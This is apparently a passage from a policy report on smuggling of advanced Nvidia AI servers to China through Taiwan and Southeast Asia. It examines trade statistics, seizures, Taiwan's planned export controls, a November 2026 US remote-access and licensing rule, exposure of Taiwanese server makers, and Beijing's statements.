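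Counts of documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over six months. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings show that these routes exist and give a minimum for the total, but a very low one, because smugglers rarely fill in paperwork honestly.

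### What the customs codes cover

Customs services classify goods by international product codes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia files servers under 8471.50, a code for computer processing units, and accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. The 2026 US chip tariff applies to goods under those two codes and 8471.80, as EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains.

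All of these codes also cover ordinary equipment. A company's email server can share a code with a B300 server, and a gaming card can share one with an AI accelerator. Unmounted processors fall under a separate heading for integrated circuits, along with many cheaper chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, which groups such codes to map the industry, warns that the codes cannot isolate AI accelerators.

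Smuggling on the scale of the Keelung and Super Micro cases is also tiny compared with Taiwan's lawful trade and would not be noticeable in monthly export totals. Taiwan exported $28.36 billion of information, communication and audio-video products in November 2025, up 170.8% from a year earlier, and the finance ministry credited graphics cards and servers, Chang Shao-wen (2025) of the news site Anue reported. At $400,000 each, the 130 servers in the Keelung case would have been worth $52 million, or less than 0.2% of that month's exports in the category. The $2.5 billion of purchases in the Super Micro case, spread over two years, come to about $104 million a month, or 0.4%.

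The ministry's monthly summaries combine Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand with the rest of Southeast Asia. The table gives year-on-year growth in Taiwan's exports of all goods, from Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record High in October* and *Taiwan Exports Hit Record High in November*.

| Destination | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +144.3% | +182.3% |
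| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | +40.0% | +31.5% |
| Japan | +19.8% | +18.2% |
| China and Hong Kong | +3.2% | +16.5% |

The export boom went overwhelmingly to American buyers. Slow growth in exports to China is not evidence against diversion, because a smuggler who declares Japan or Indonesia as the destination adds to those countries' figures instead. Month-to-month swings also mean little. Taiwan's total exports grew 69.9% year on year in January 2026 but only 20.6% in February, partly because the Lunar New Year holiday fell in a different month than in 2025.

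### The surge in shipments to Malaysia

The trade figures that raised the most suspicion were for shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia in early 2025. According to *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, which relays Taiwanese trade data posted on X, Taiwan shipped Malaysia $1.12 billion worth of what the post called GPUs in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April, a total of about $6.4 billion.

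The percentages are less informative than they look. A rise of 3,400% to $1.96 billion implies a base of about $56 million, so a few large orders could have caused the increase. Tom's Hardware reported a 366% rise for March, apparently because it used a different set of codes.

Several lawful reasons could explain such a surge. Malaysia is a major centre for assembling AI servers, and a Taiwanese company may send boards there and ship the finished machines to the United States, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). Malaysia is also building its own data centres. Investment in them since 2021 had passed RM184.7 billion (about $43.6 billion) by mid-2025, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025). Honest buyers may also have ordered early to avoid the worldwide US permit rules due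 to start on 15 May 2025.

Some of the $6.4 billion in servers may still have gone on to China. The export figures would be the same either way, because they don't cover what happened after the servers landed. Detecting diversion requires a second set of records from further along the route.

### Re-exports and partner countries' records

Taiwan's trade statistics record the destination that the exporter names on the customs form. If someone there re-exports the goods, the second shipment appears in that country's records, and Taiwan's still show the original destination. In the Keelung case, 50 of the servers that allegedly reached China would count as exports to Indonesia if the forms named Indonesia.

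Another example, involving Gigabyte, emerged at the end of November 2026. Chinese loan records described a rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai, and the company said that its racks had gone to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The export record could be accurate even if the rack ended up in Shanghai.

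Goods that only pass through Taiwan, such as Super Micro's American-built servers, cause the opposite problem. If they cleared Taiwanese customs, they would count once as American exports and again as Taiwanese re-exports. If they stayed in a bonded area, Taiwan's ordinary trade figures might miss them. Re-exports can greatly inflate the totals. Hong Kong makes very little of this hardware, but according to an Allianz Trade study described in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, it supplied 11% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, nearly as much as Taiwan's 12%.

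Comparing two countries' records of the same trade reveals more. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese customs data because selling these chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them. The exporter in Malaysia, however, has a strong incentive to declare another product or destination.

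The $3.2 billion gap also has an innocent explanation. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they are sent next. If a factory in Penang sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also not have been AI servers. If all of them were eight-GPU AI servers at $300,000 to $400,000 each, $3.2 billion would have bought roughly 64,000 to 85,000 chips, or 14% to 18% of Epoch AI's total for the two years, so the gap is at least compatible with that estimate.

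Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for Taiwan. It would be well worth doing, because China's records of Taiwanese-made servers could include ones that left Taiwan under a false destination. The comparison is awkward to make with international datasets such as the widely used BACI, which reconciles importers' and exporters' figures but puts Taiwan under "Other Asia".

The easily found figures for trade by partner cover all goods, from servers to machine parts, and show no clear trend. The volume of Hong Kong's imports from Taiwan rose 16.1% in the first ten months of 2025, according to the Hong Kong government (2025). In the first five months of 2026 the volume fell 3.8% but prices rose 9.1%, so the value rose by about 5% (Hong Kong government (2026) figures). The volume of Hong Kong's imports from Vietnam rose 78.3% in the same five months. Vietnam is a known smuggling route,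 but it is also a large electronics exporter, so the increase isn't evidence of more server shipments. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan were RM1.1 billion higher in December 2025 than a year before, according to its statistics department, DOSM (2026).

Unlike trade totals, records of individual shipments can show the route hardware took. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an open-source investigation, identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips bound for two Chinese companies. On one route, chips went from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam, where the company Etron Vietnam had links to a buyer in Suzhou. The six shipments were worth $642,060 in total, about the price of two servers.

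### The Keelung seizure as a share of the flow

The 50 servers that Taiwanese investigators first reported seizing in Keelung can be set against Epoch AI's annual estimate:

50 servers × 8 chips = 400 chips

400 ÷ 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 = 0.14%

The seized chips were 0.36% of the number smuggled that year by Epoch AI's low estimate of 110,000, and 0.05% by its high estimate of 751,000. The share is somewhat higher by computing power, because Blackwells are faster than the average smuggled chip. The seizure comes to about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the 480,000 estimated for 2025.

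The calculation assumes eight chips in each server, the usual number for the B300s that prosecutors describe in 台灣大紀元's *美超微高階AI伺服器走私鏈曝光 74台運中國撈6.7億*. A personal blog post, *毒品案引出「7億AI晶片」走私鏈* (dodobear, 2026), calls them GB300s, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips. But it values the 50 machines at NT$700 million, or about $440,000 each, far too little for a rack.

The 0.14% figure also assumes that smuggling in 2026 ran at the 2025 rate, since nobody has a comparable figure for 2026, when the servers were seized. The most serious problem is that the seized servers never reached China, while Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that did. The figure therefore compares the size of the seizure with the size of the estimated flow, and does not measure Taiwan's share of smuggling or the proportion of smuggled chips that Taiwan catches.

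The 74 servers that allegedly did arrive are a better comparison. They held 592 chips, or 0.21% of a year's flow at the central estimate, so it would take more than 470 such deliveries to make up the full amount. The data don't show whether there are many more schemes of this size or whether most of the hardware moves in much larger ones, as the New York case suggests.

### Taiwan's unmeasured share

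Neither CNAS nor Epoch AI breaks down its total by route, so neither shows how much passed through Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. It estimates that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The share of hardware that reaches China through Taiwan depends partly on what "through Taiwan" means. If it means chips that TSMC made there, the share is close to 100%. That figure doesn't measure smuggling from Taiwan, because most of those chips first left the island in lawful sales.

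A more useful measure would count servers that left Taiwan after someone had arranged to send them to China, since those are the ones the planned offence would cover. The New York case accounts for about half the chips on Epoch AI's list, and Super Micro delivered many of the servers in that case from Taiwan. These facts do not show that Taiwan's share is as high as half, because the case is unproven, prosecutors have not said how many of the servers took that route, and the list contains only schemes that came to light. Epoch AI's count for the case may also be too high, since it implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-GPU server, which is low for an order that was half Blackwells.

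A third possible measure covers only servers that people bought in Taiwan by falsely promising to keep them there. The only public figure for these is Keelung's 130. The true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to a few tens of per cent, so any claim that Taiwan is a major or a minor route is, for now, a guess.

### The black market since June 2026

Nobody has published a consistent series of black-market prices or volumes that spans either June 2026, when Taiwan's government said it was preparing tighter controls, or the October announcement. Only scattered signs suggest that demand continued.

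In early July DIGITIMES's *美超微狂出包、走私中國頻傳 NVIDIA出貨設14道關卡嚴審* (2026) reported that Chinese technology companies were paying premiums for AI servers in several countries. In late November *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by the data company WireScreen, found Chinese companies advertising restricted Nvidia chips on their websites, with some offering to ship them to Russia. The advertisements do not prove that these companies had the chips, but they show that the companies saw no need to hide their offers.

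Malaysian customs made two similar seizures four months apart. In June officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers declared as computer components and bound for another destination in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The headline's S$16.7 million is about US$13 million, or US$180,000 per server, which suggests older or smaller machines than the ones in Keelung. In late October officials announced the second seizure, of servers worth $12.2 million declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Those servers had come from an Asian country that the officials did not name. The two seizures show that people were still trying to smuggle servers after June, but not whether more or fewer were trying, because the number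 of seizures also depends on how hard customs officers look.

Even a clear change in prices would be hard to attribute to Taiwan. In November the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Indonesia was the main route in the Keelung case, so that rule alone could raise smugglers' costs. Nvidia also suspended some deliveries to Southeast Asia that month and stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and either step could push buyers towards the black market.

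Beijing could affect prices more than any of these. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026), citing Reuters reporting, discusses roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. That is more than twice the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in all of 2025. If China let them in, the price of smuggled Hopper chips would probably fall sharply whatever Taiwan did. When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand on the grey market appeared to drop. Admitting the H200s might hardly change the price of B300s, because an H200 is a poor substitute for one.

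A rush to ship before the October plan takes effect could also raise volumes and lower prices for a while, the opposite of what the plan might do afterward. A researcher who saw that pattern in early 2027 might conclude that the plan had failed, although its penalties had not yet begun. A fairer test would track the price of one server model from the same sellers before and after the starting date, and compare servers from Taiwan with the same model from elsewhere.

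## Company disclosures: which Taiwanese firms are exposed and what they have done

Taiwan's plan was still under review in early December 2026, so it had not blocked any orders. Server makers' delays that autumn came from a US rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for AI chips going to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. Gigabyte held back some orders because of the rule. Taiwan's plan poses more risk to firms like Gigabyte, which sell servers under their own names to many smaller buyers, than to the big contract manufacturers. Foxconn and Quanta build far more AI servers, but mostly for American cloud companies that run the machines themselves.

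### What company accounts can show

Companies listed in Taiwan, such as Quanta, publish their total sales every month, but those totals do not show where the goods went. Annual accounts divide revenue by country, but a company may count a sale in the country where it sends the invoice. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary recorded $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026). That revenue represents far more hardware than Singapore's data centres could hold. Nvidia has told investors that customers are often invoiced in Singapore but take delivery elsewhere.

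A firm's total sales to China are also a poor measure of exposure, since they may consist of phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Lawful shipments from Taiwan to China of AI servers above the American thresholds should be close to zero at every firm, because BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence. Taiwan's plan would therefore cost firms very little lawful revenue, unless the ministry sets its threshold low enough to cover servers that Washington allows. Firms face larger risks from permit requirements, delays and prosecutions.

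Sales to Southeast Asia are lawful and can be large. The region accounts for 20% to 25% of Gigabyte's server business, according to *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service SunMedia. The article gives no such figure for Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, and a figure from Asus or MSI would help show whether Gigabyte is unusual.

| Group | Who chooses the end user | Likely exposure under Taiwan's plan | Position by 8 December |
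|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturers: Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec, Pegatron | The cloud company or brand that places the order | Many permits; a trading suspension if staff help a smuggler | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assessing the new US licences |
| Own-brand makers: Asus, Gigabyte, MSI | The maker or its distributor | Prosecution if staff know the real destination | Gigabyte holding some Southeast Asian orders |
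| Distributors, such as Albatron | The distributor | The highest, if they export the servers themselves | An Albatron manager among the Keelung defendants |
| Data centre operators, such as Chief Telecom | The operator, when it rents out computing power | Low, unless staff help with a false sale | Chief Telecom cooperating with investigators |
| Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro | Shared with server makers and resellers | Mostly through employees in Taiwan | Nvidia reviewing some Taiwan shipments; Super Micro's board reviewing some transactions |

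### Contract manufacturers

When Taiwan's plan first leaked in June, TrendForce reported in *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026) that Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec make most of the world's AI servers and that the plan raised risks for server makers. The firms' size does not show how much of their hardware is smuggled. None of the five is a defendant in the Keelung or New York cases.

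Their customers are one reason. A cloud company that orders 1,000 racks names the delivery address and installs the racks in its own data centre, so the manufacturer has little reason to doubt who the end user is, though it has almost no say over it. When the manufacturer builds for another server brand, the brand finds the buyer, and the manufacturer may never learn who it was.

The plan could still give these firms a lot of paperwork, because most of their servers go to the United States and would need Taiwanese permits. The apparent exemption for approved firms would spare them most of this, so they have good reason to want it kept. The ministry could keep the exemption for exports to the United States and drop it for exports to Japan.

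Pegatron expects its server business to keep growing in 2027, SunMedia reports, helped by Nvidia's next generation and by custom chips, which are accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves. A Taiwanese threshold based on processing power would also cover custom chips, so a manufacturer could not avoid the permits by building fewer Nvidia machines.

### Makers that sell under their own names

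Asus, Gigabyte and MSI find their own buyers, many of them smaller companies in countries where the maker has only a sales office or a distributor. Because they can refuse a suspicious customer, they have more control than a contract manufacturer, but prosecutors also have more reason to ask what their sales staff knew.

Gigabyte has had to give the most detailed explanation. Bloomberg reported on 27 November that a Gigabyte rack with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Newtalk's *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國* (2026) says that two Chinese companies had pledged equipment there as loan collateral, and that Bloomberg matched serial numbers from Chinese documents with a public warranty database. Gigabyte confirmed that the numbers belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said it did not know how the rack could have reached Shanghai and had not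 yet confirmed that it was there.

Gigabyte calls itself a victim and says it had an American export licence for the shipment, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). The licence is a little puzzling, because sales to Malaysia did not ordinarily need one in 2025. Gigabyte may have been cautious, since the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that Washington had stopped enforcing. A licence would have been compulsory if the customer had a Chinese parent company, but Gigabyte has not named the customer.

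AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that the rack may not be an isolated case. Gigabyte believed it had made further small shipments to the same customer. Shipping records list its server unit, Giga Computing, among the suppliers of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in late November, so sales before then may have been lawful.

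Taiwan's planned offence would apply to Gigabyte only if someone there knew the rack was bound for the mainland, and nothing public suggests that anyone did. Neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company by 30 November. But Gigabyte has less excuse than most for weak controls, because its subsidiary GIGAIPC has already been convicted over the computers meant for Iran.

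### Distributors and data centre operators

A distributor usually knows the buyer better than the manufacturer does, and may be the only firm in the chain that has met the buyer. It also has less to lose, since the owner of a small trading company can close it and register another, while a suspension from exporting could cost Quanta billions of dollars. For such traders, the prison sentence matters more than the penalties on companies, if the authorities can find them.

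The plan may push this business towards sales within Taiwan, which the planned offence covers poorly. A cautious but unscrupulous distributor would then have a reason to stop asking what its local customers do with the servers.

Data centre operators have far more to fear from the new US rule than from Taiwan's plan.

### Nvidia, AMD and Super Micro

Nvidia excluded data-centre sales to China from its $108 billion revenue forecast for the quarter to 25 October, according to *Smuggling Nvidia Chips Into China Is About to Become a Crime* (Ehsan, 2026). Its licensed sales there that quarter were about 2% of the forecast, so losing all of them would reduce its revenue only slightly.

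Nvidia also earns revenue from smuggled servers, which it records under the country the first buyer claimed to be in. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, which would be worth roughly $10 billion at $35,000 each. Nvidia could probably sell most of those chips to other buyers while demand exceeds supply. AMD faces the same rules, but most publicly known diversion cases involve Nvidia chips.

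Super Micro has the most to lose of the three. It builds servers in Taiwan, two of its former sales managers there face trial, and American prosecutors accuse a co-founder. Ehsan writes that its board has disclosed an independent review of certain transactions connected with export controls. Under Taiwan's plan, the company could also face an export suspension.

### What the US rule of November 2026 requires

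For years, a Chinese company could lawfully rent remote access to chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When BIS announced the new rule, it said the aim was to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

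The rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has three main parts. It uses the term "super intelligence", following an executive order, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it covers the same chips.

| Part | What it requires | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | A licence to supply chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that the supplier knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |
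| Five countries | A licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports |
| Chip production | Fewer ways for chip factories and packaging firms to show that a customer's chip is not a controlled one | Depends on where the chip's designer or its parent is based |

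"Chinese companies" in the table is shorthand. The first part covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The volume becomes significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster. Using the score of about 15,800 for one H200:

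12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

A data centre in Japan could therefore rent 500 H200s to a company in Beijing without reaching the limit. If it ran another 500 for the same customer at a linked site in Taiwan, all 1,000 would count together and exceed the limit. Sites are linked if they share work and data as a single system. This is common in cloud computing, so an operator may reach the limit without realising it.

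A licence can also become necessary after delivery. A data centre operator that starts with local customers must apply if it later rents significant capacity to a Chinese company. Operators already renting out such capacity when the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

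A maker in Taiwan has to follow these rules because the FDPR covers its servers wherever they are going. To sell a rack to a Malaysian cloud company, it now needs an American licence, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. It needs no licence to sell the same rack to an American company's data centre nearby, although someone must report the sale. This difference favours the contract manufacturers, which have American customers, over Gigabyte.

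Press accounts have described the rule in incompatible ways. The restricted data centres can be anywhere, as long as the customer is tied to a country under an arms embargo, but the summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the data centres themselves in those countries. SETN's *川習會前夕出招！川普擴大AI晶片管制* (2026) describes the remote-access control as aimed at data centres in the five named countries, which merges the first two parts of the rule. SunMedia ties the licences to where the chip's designer is, a feature of the third part. It also calls the whole rule a draft, but it is an interim final rule, already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

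Taiwan is not one of the five countries, but the Commerce Secretary can add more. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. For Taiwan, whose exports go largely to the United States, that is a much bigger threat than any penalty on a single server maker. It gives the government a reason to finish its own listing quickly and the large manufacturers a reason to support it.

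### Which orders the rule has delayed

Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Nvidia suspended server deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in late November. The reported suspension did not include Brazil, the fifth country. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

Gigabyte has paused some Southeast Asian server orders until it has the licences, according to SunMedia, and says customers still want the servers. SETN reported in *輝達GB300遭爆流入中國！彭博點名技嘉 公司深夜發重訊澄清出貨流向* (2026) that the company told investors it would help buyers apply, change the order of its shipments in the meantime and avoid any effect on inventory or results. Gigabyte also kept its forecast of strong growth in 2027.

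This is plausible if the wait is short. Pausing all Southeast Asian server sales for three months would postpone about 5% to 6% of Gigabyte's annual server business, and the company has paused only some of them. While AI servers are scarce, it can also offer the machines to buyers elsewhere. A long wait would be harder to make up for, especially if the local customers could not get licences at all. Gigabyte has not published the value of the paused orders.

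In early December a rumour spread that Nvidia had told its contract manufacturers to stop shipping. People in the supply chain said it was "not a complete freeze", and Foxconn and Quanta had received no instruction to pause or delay shipments, according to DIGITIMES's *鴻海、廣達未獲指示！ NVIDIA出貨傳按暫停、然供應鏈坦言「非全面凍結」* (2026). Asus and the contract manufacturer Compal issued clarifications through the stock exchange. The phrase "not a complete freeze" does not rule out a partial one, which would fit the known suspension in Southeast Asia.

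Kung, the economy minister, told reporters on 8 December that he had heard of no delayed shipments. In Lin's fuller quotation, he said only that the Americans had not told the ministry of any delays. The press had reported Gigabyte's paused orders the day before. Kung was answering a question about the Nvidia affair, so he may not have had those orders in mind. Either way, his statement is weak evidence that shipments were on time.

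Taiwan's plan cannot have caused any of these delays, because the paused orders were for Southeast Asia, the firms were waiting for American licences, and the Taiwanese measure was still under review on 6 December. The plan may already have made some firms more careful about whom they sell to, but they have had stronger reasons to be careful since the arrests in Keelung.

The two effects will be harder to separate once Taiwan lists AI servers. A rack bound for a Malaysian buyer will then need both an American licence and a Taiwanese permit, and outsiders won't know which one caused a delay. Sales to Germany would be a better test. They ordinarily need no American licence unless the data centre serves Chinese companies, so new delays there would probably come from Taiwan's permits. The plan Chuang described to align Taiwan's rules with the FDPR could complicate this comparison if the ministry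 also copied the remote-access control.

### Share prices

Investors do not seem to have treated the October announcement as important news. The table shows how three American-listed shares moved on 16 October, according to Ehsan, and how Gigabyte's shares moved on the morning of 30 November, according to AsiaOne. The Nasdaq figure comes from a market summary beside Ehsan's article and appears to be for 16 October.

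| Date | Share | Change | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Nvidia | −1.43% | Nasdaq 100: −2.32% |
| 16 October | TSMC, US-listed shares | −2.28% | Nasdaq 100: −2.32% |
| 16 October | Super Micro | −9.86% | Nasdaq 100: −2.32% |
| 30 November | Gigabyte | Nearly −6% | Taiwan's main index: +2.5% |

Nvidia and TSMC did no worse than other technology shares that day. Super Micro did much worse, but its shares fell 24.43% over the whole week. If that figure includes Friday the 16th, they had already lost about 16% in the four trading days before Kung confirmed the plan. Sun, the broker in the New York case, had pleaded guilty on 8 October, and chip shares in general were falling. Ehsan thinks the day's moves had little to do with Taiwan.

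These shares are also a poor guide to the effect on Taiwanese server makers. Foxconn, Quanta and Gigabyte trade in Taipei, where the market closes in the early afternoon, so part of any reaction to Kung's comments may have come on Monday 19 October. Investors had also known since June that the government was considering controls on all Chinese customers, and Kung gave no date or product list they could have used to calculate the cost.

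The effect of the June news on share prices is also hard to isolate, because Bloomberg's report came out on 9 June, the same day the ministry added 265 organisations to Taiwan's entity list and removed 13. A fall in a server maker's shares on 10 June might have been a response to either. A proper test would compare the shares of several server makers with Taiwan's main index that day, but it would still capture only the effect of news that investors had not expected.

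The fall in Gigabyte's shares is the clearest reaction, because the news was about one company and the market was rising strongly after Taiwan's elections. Gigabyte trailed the market by about eight percentage points on Monday, when investors in Taipei had their first chance to respond to Bloomberg's Friday report that a Gigabyte rack was in Shanghai. They were also reacting to a possible US government response, and the shares fell even though Gigabyte had issued a denial over the weekend. A link to an actual diversion case seems to worry investors more than a Taiwanese law without a date.

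The shipment rumours and wider worries about controls may have moved the whole Taipei market on 8 December. Lin reported that it fell by more than 600 points, about 1.5%, in the morning but finished 90 points higher. Foreign investors still sold a net NT$24.9 billion (about US$770 million) of shares that day.

### Checking customers, end users and resale

Chip and server companies have added to the checks they already run on buyers. By July, Nvidia was putting shipments through 14 checkpoints, according to DIGITIMES. More checkpoints help only if they test different things. In the Keelung case, for example, more approvals of the same allegedly false site check would not have stopped the sale.

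Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing that they will not divert its servers. It also tells them not to rent computing power to companies with Chinese backing, which is stricter than the US rule, which has a volume limit and allows for licences. These promises give Gigabyte grounds to cut off or sue a customer, but they do little to stop one who intends to lie.

After the Bloomberg report, Gigabyte compared its own records with customs documents and asked the Malaysian customer for proof of where the equipment was. It traced the serial numbers within days, but it started looking almost a year after the shipment, because journalists had found the rack. A server maker could do the same search routinely, for example by asking customers a few months after delivery to run a program that reports each machine's serial number and location. Its warranty records might also show repair requests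 for machines in the wrong country.

The US rule now requires exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate whether a customer has direct or indirect Chinese owners. A server maker must also consider who will rent the machines, because it needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

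Nobody has published a reliable figure for what these measures cost. Taiwan's *United Daily News* quoted industry insiders in June as saying the planned ban "is bound to increase corporate compliance costs", according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper and opposes the plan, but the prediction is hardly controversial.

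A rough calculation suggests that delay will cost more than checking. If an independent site inspection costs US$20,000, it would add less than 0.04% to the price of an order like the one in Keelung (130 servers at about $400,000 each), and about 0.8% to an order for six servers. If the maker of the 130 servers had to hold them for 60 days while waiting for a licence, and borrowed at 6% a year to do so, the interest would come to about $510,000, or 1% of the order, which matters in a business with thin margins. The ministry could therefore reduce the cost of its plan most by deciding permits quickly, while still insisting on thorough inspections.

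### What the industry wants

Jason Chen, chairman of the computer maker Acer, said on 8 December that American supervision had never relaxed and that companies already checking their customers were little affected. Lin reported that Chen also urged members of Taiwan's computer industry association to keep close track of who their customers and end users were.

Chen was talking about the American controls, not about what a Taiwanese criminal offence would do. Acer is best known for personal computers and has less at stake than Gigabyte or Quanta. Chen is probably right about a firm that sells to large, established customers. But Gigabyte checked its buyers and still had to pause orders, because the new licence requirement also applies to honest Malaysian companies.

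Some in the industry want the government to certify supply chains as "non-red", meaning free of Chinese involvement, so that firms know what standard to meet. Certification would help smaller makers, which cannot easily investigate the owners of a company in Jakarta, and would give courts a standard for judging their conduct. But smugglers could obtain certificates too. Flying Tiger was already on Nvidia's list of approved customers when it ordered the 130 servers, and a scheme that certified companies only once would have the same weakness. A scheme that also tracked servers by serial number after delivery would be more useful but more expensive.

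Liu Meng-chun, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, told a seminar that technology competition was moving from tariffs to security rules and protectionism, and that compliance had become a condition for entering markets. His colleague Wu Chia-hsun warned that Taiwanese firms could face conflicting demands from American and Chinese law, SunMedia reported. A server maker that refuses a Chinese customer to comply with American law may still have factories, staff or other customers in China.

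Forecasters do not expect the controls to end the boom. The Industrial Technology Research Institute predicts that the output of Taiwan's electronics and information industry will grow by 19.9% in 2027, according to Lin. Lin Chang-ching, an economist at Academia Sinica, was more cautious and said the outlook depended on whether the market could absorb the orders.

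## China's statements and countermeasures

Chinese officials have condemned Taiwan's plan to control AI servers, but as of early December 2026 they were not known to have announced any penalty for it. China imposed sanctions on eight Taiwanese organisations in July 2025, which some analysts connect with Taiwan's chip controls. However, the sanctions targeted makers of warships and military aircraft, and came 11 months before the server plan became public. China's own policy on Nvidia chips probably affects smuggling more than anything it has done to Taiwan.

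### What officials said

Most of China's replies have come from the Taiwan Affairs Office, the part of its cabinet that handles Taiwan policy. The foreign ministry often leaves such questions to the office because Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a foreign country.

On 17 June, eight days after Bloomberg reported the plan to make unauthorised AI chip exports a crime, a reporter asked the office about it. Its spokesman, Chen Binhua, said that if the story was true, Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) was cutting industrial ties to win American support for independence. He predicted that Taiwan would lose its lead in chips sooner as a result, and invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) reports that he called the DPP's conduct reckless, but the Chinese phrase that China News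 Service printed, 丧心病狂, is closer to "deranged". He did not threaten countermeasures in either version.

China came closest to replying to the 16 October announcement on 4 November, when another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, was asked about "recent statements" from Taiwan on tighter controls for high-tech products. She said that such moves obstructed normal business and that attempts to contain the mainland would never stop its progress, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). In Xinhua's account, neither the reporter nor Zhu mentioned 16 October or a criminal offence. The reporter may have been referring to the 2 November hearing in Taiwan's parliament, where the economic affairs ministry had supported tighter controls.

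No Chinese official appears to have replied specifically to the Taiwanese ministry's statement of 6 December that its measures were still under review. At a Taiwan Affairs Office briefing on 2 December, Zhu was asked about a reported $22.6 billion TSMC investment in Texas and accused the DPP of "kneeling to the US and selling out Taiwan", China Central Television reported. The office usually briefs reporters every other Wednesday, so its next regular briefing would be on 16 December.

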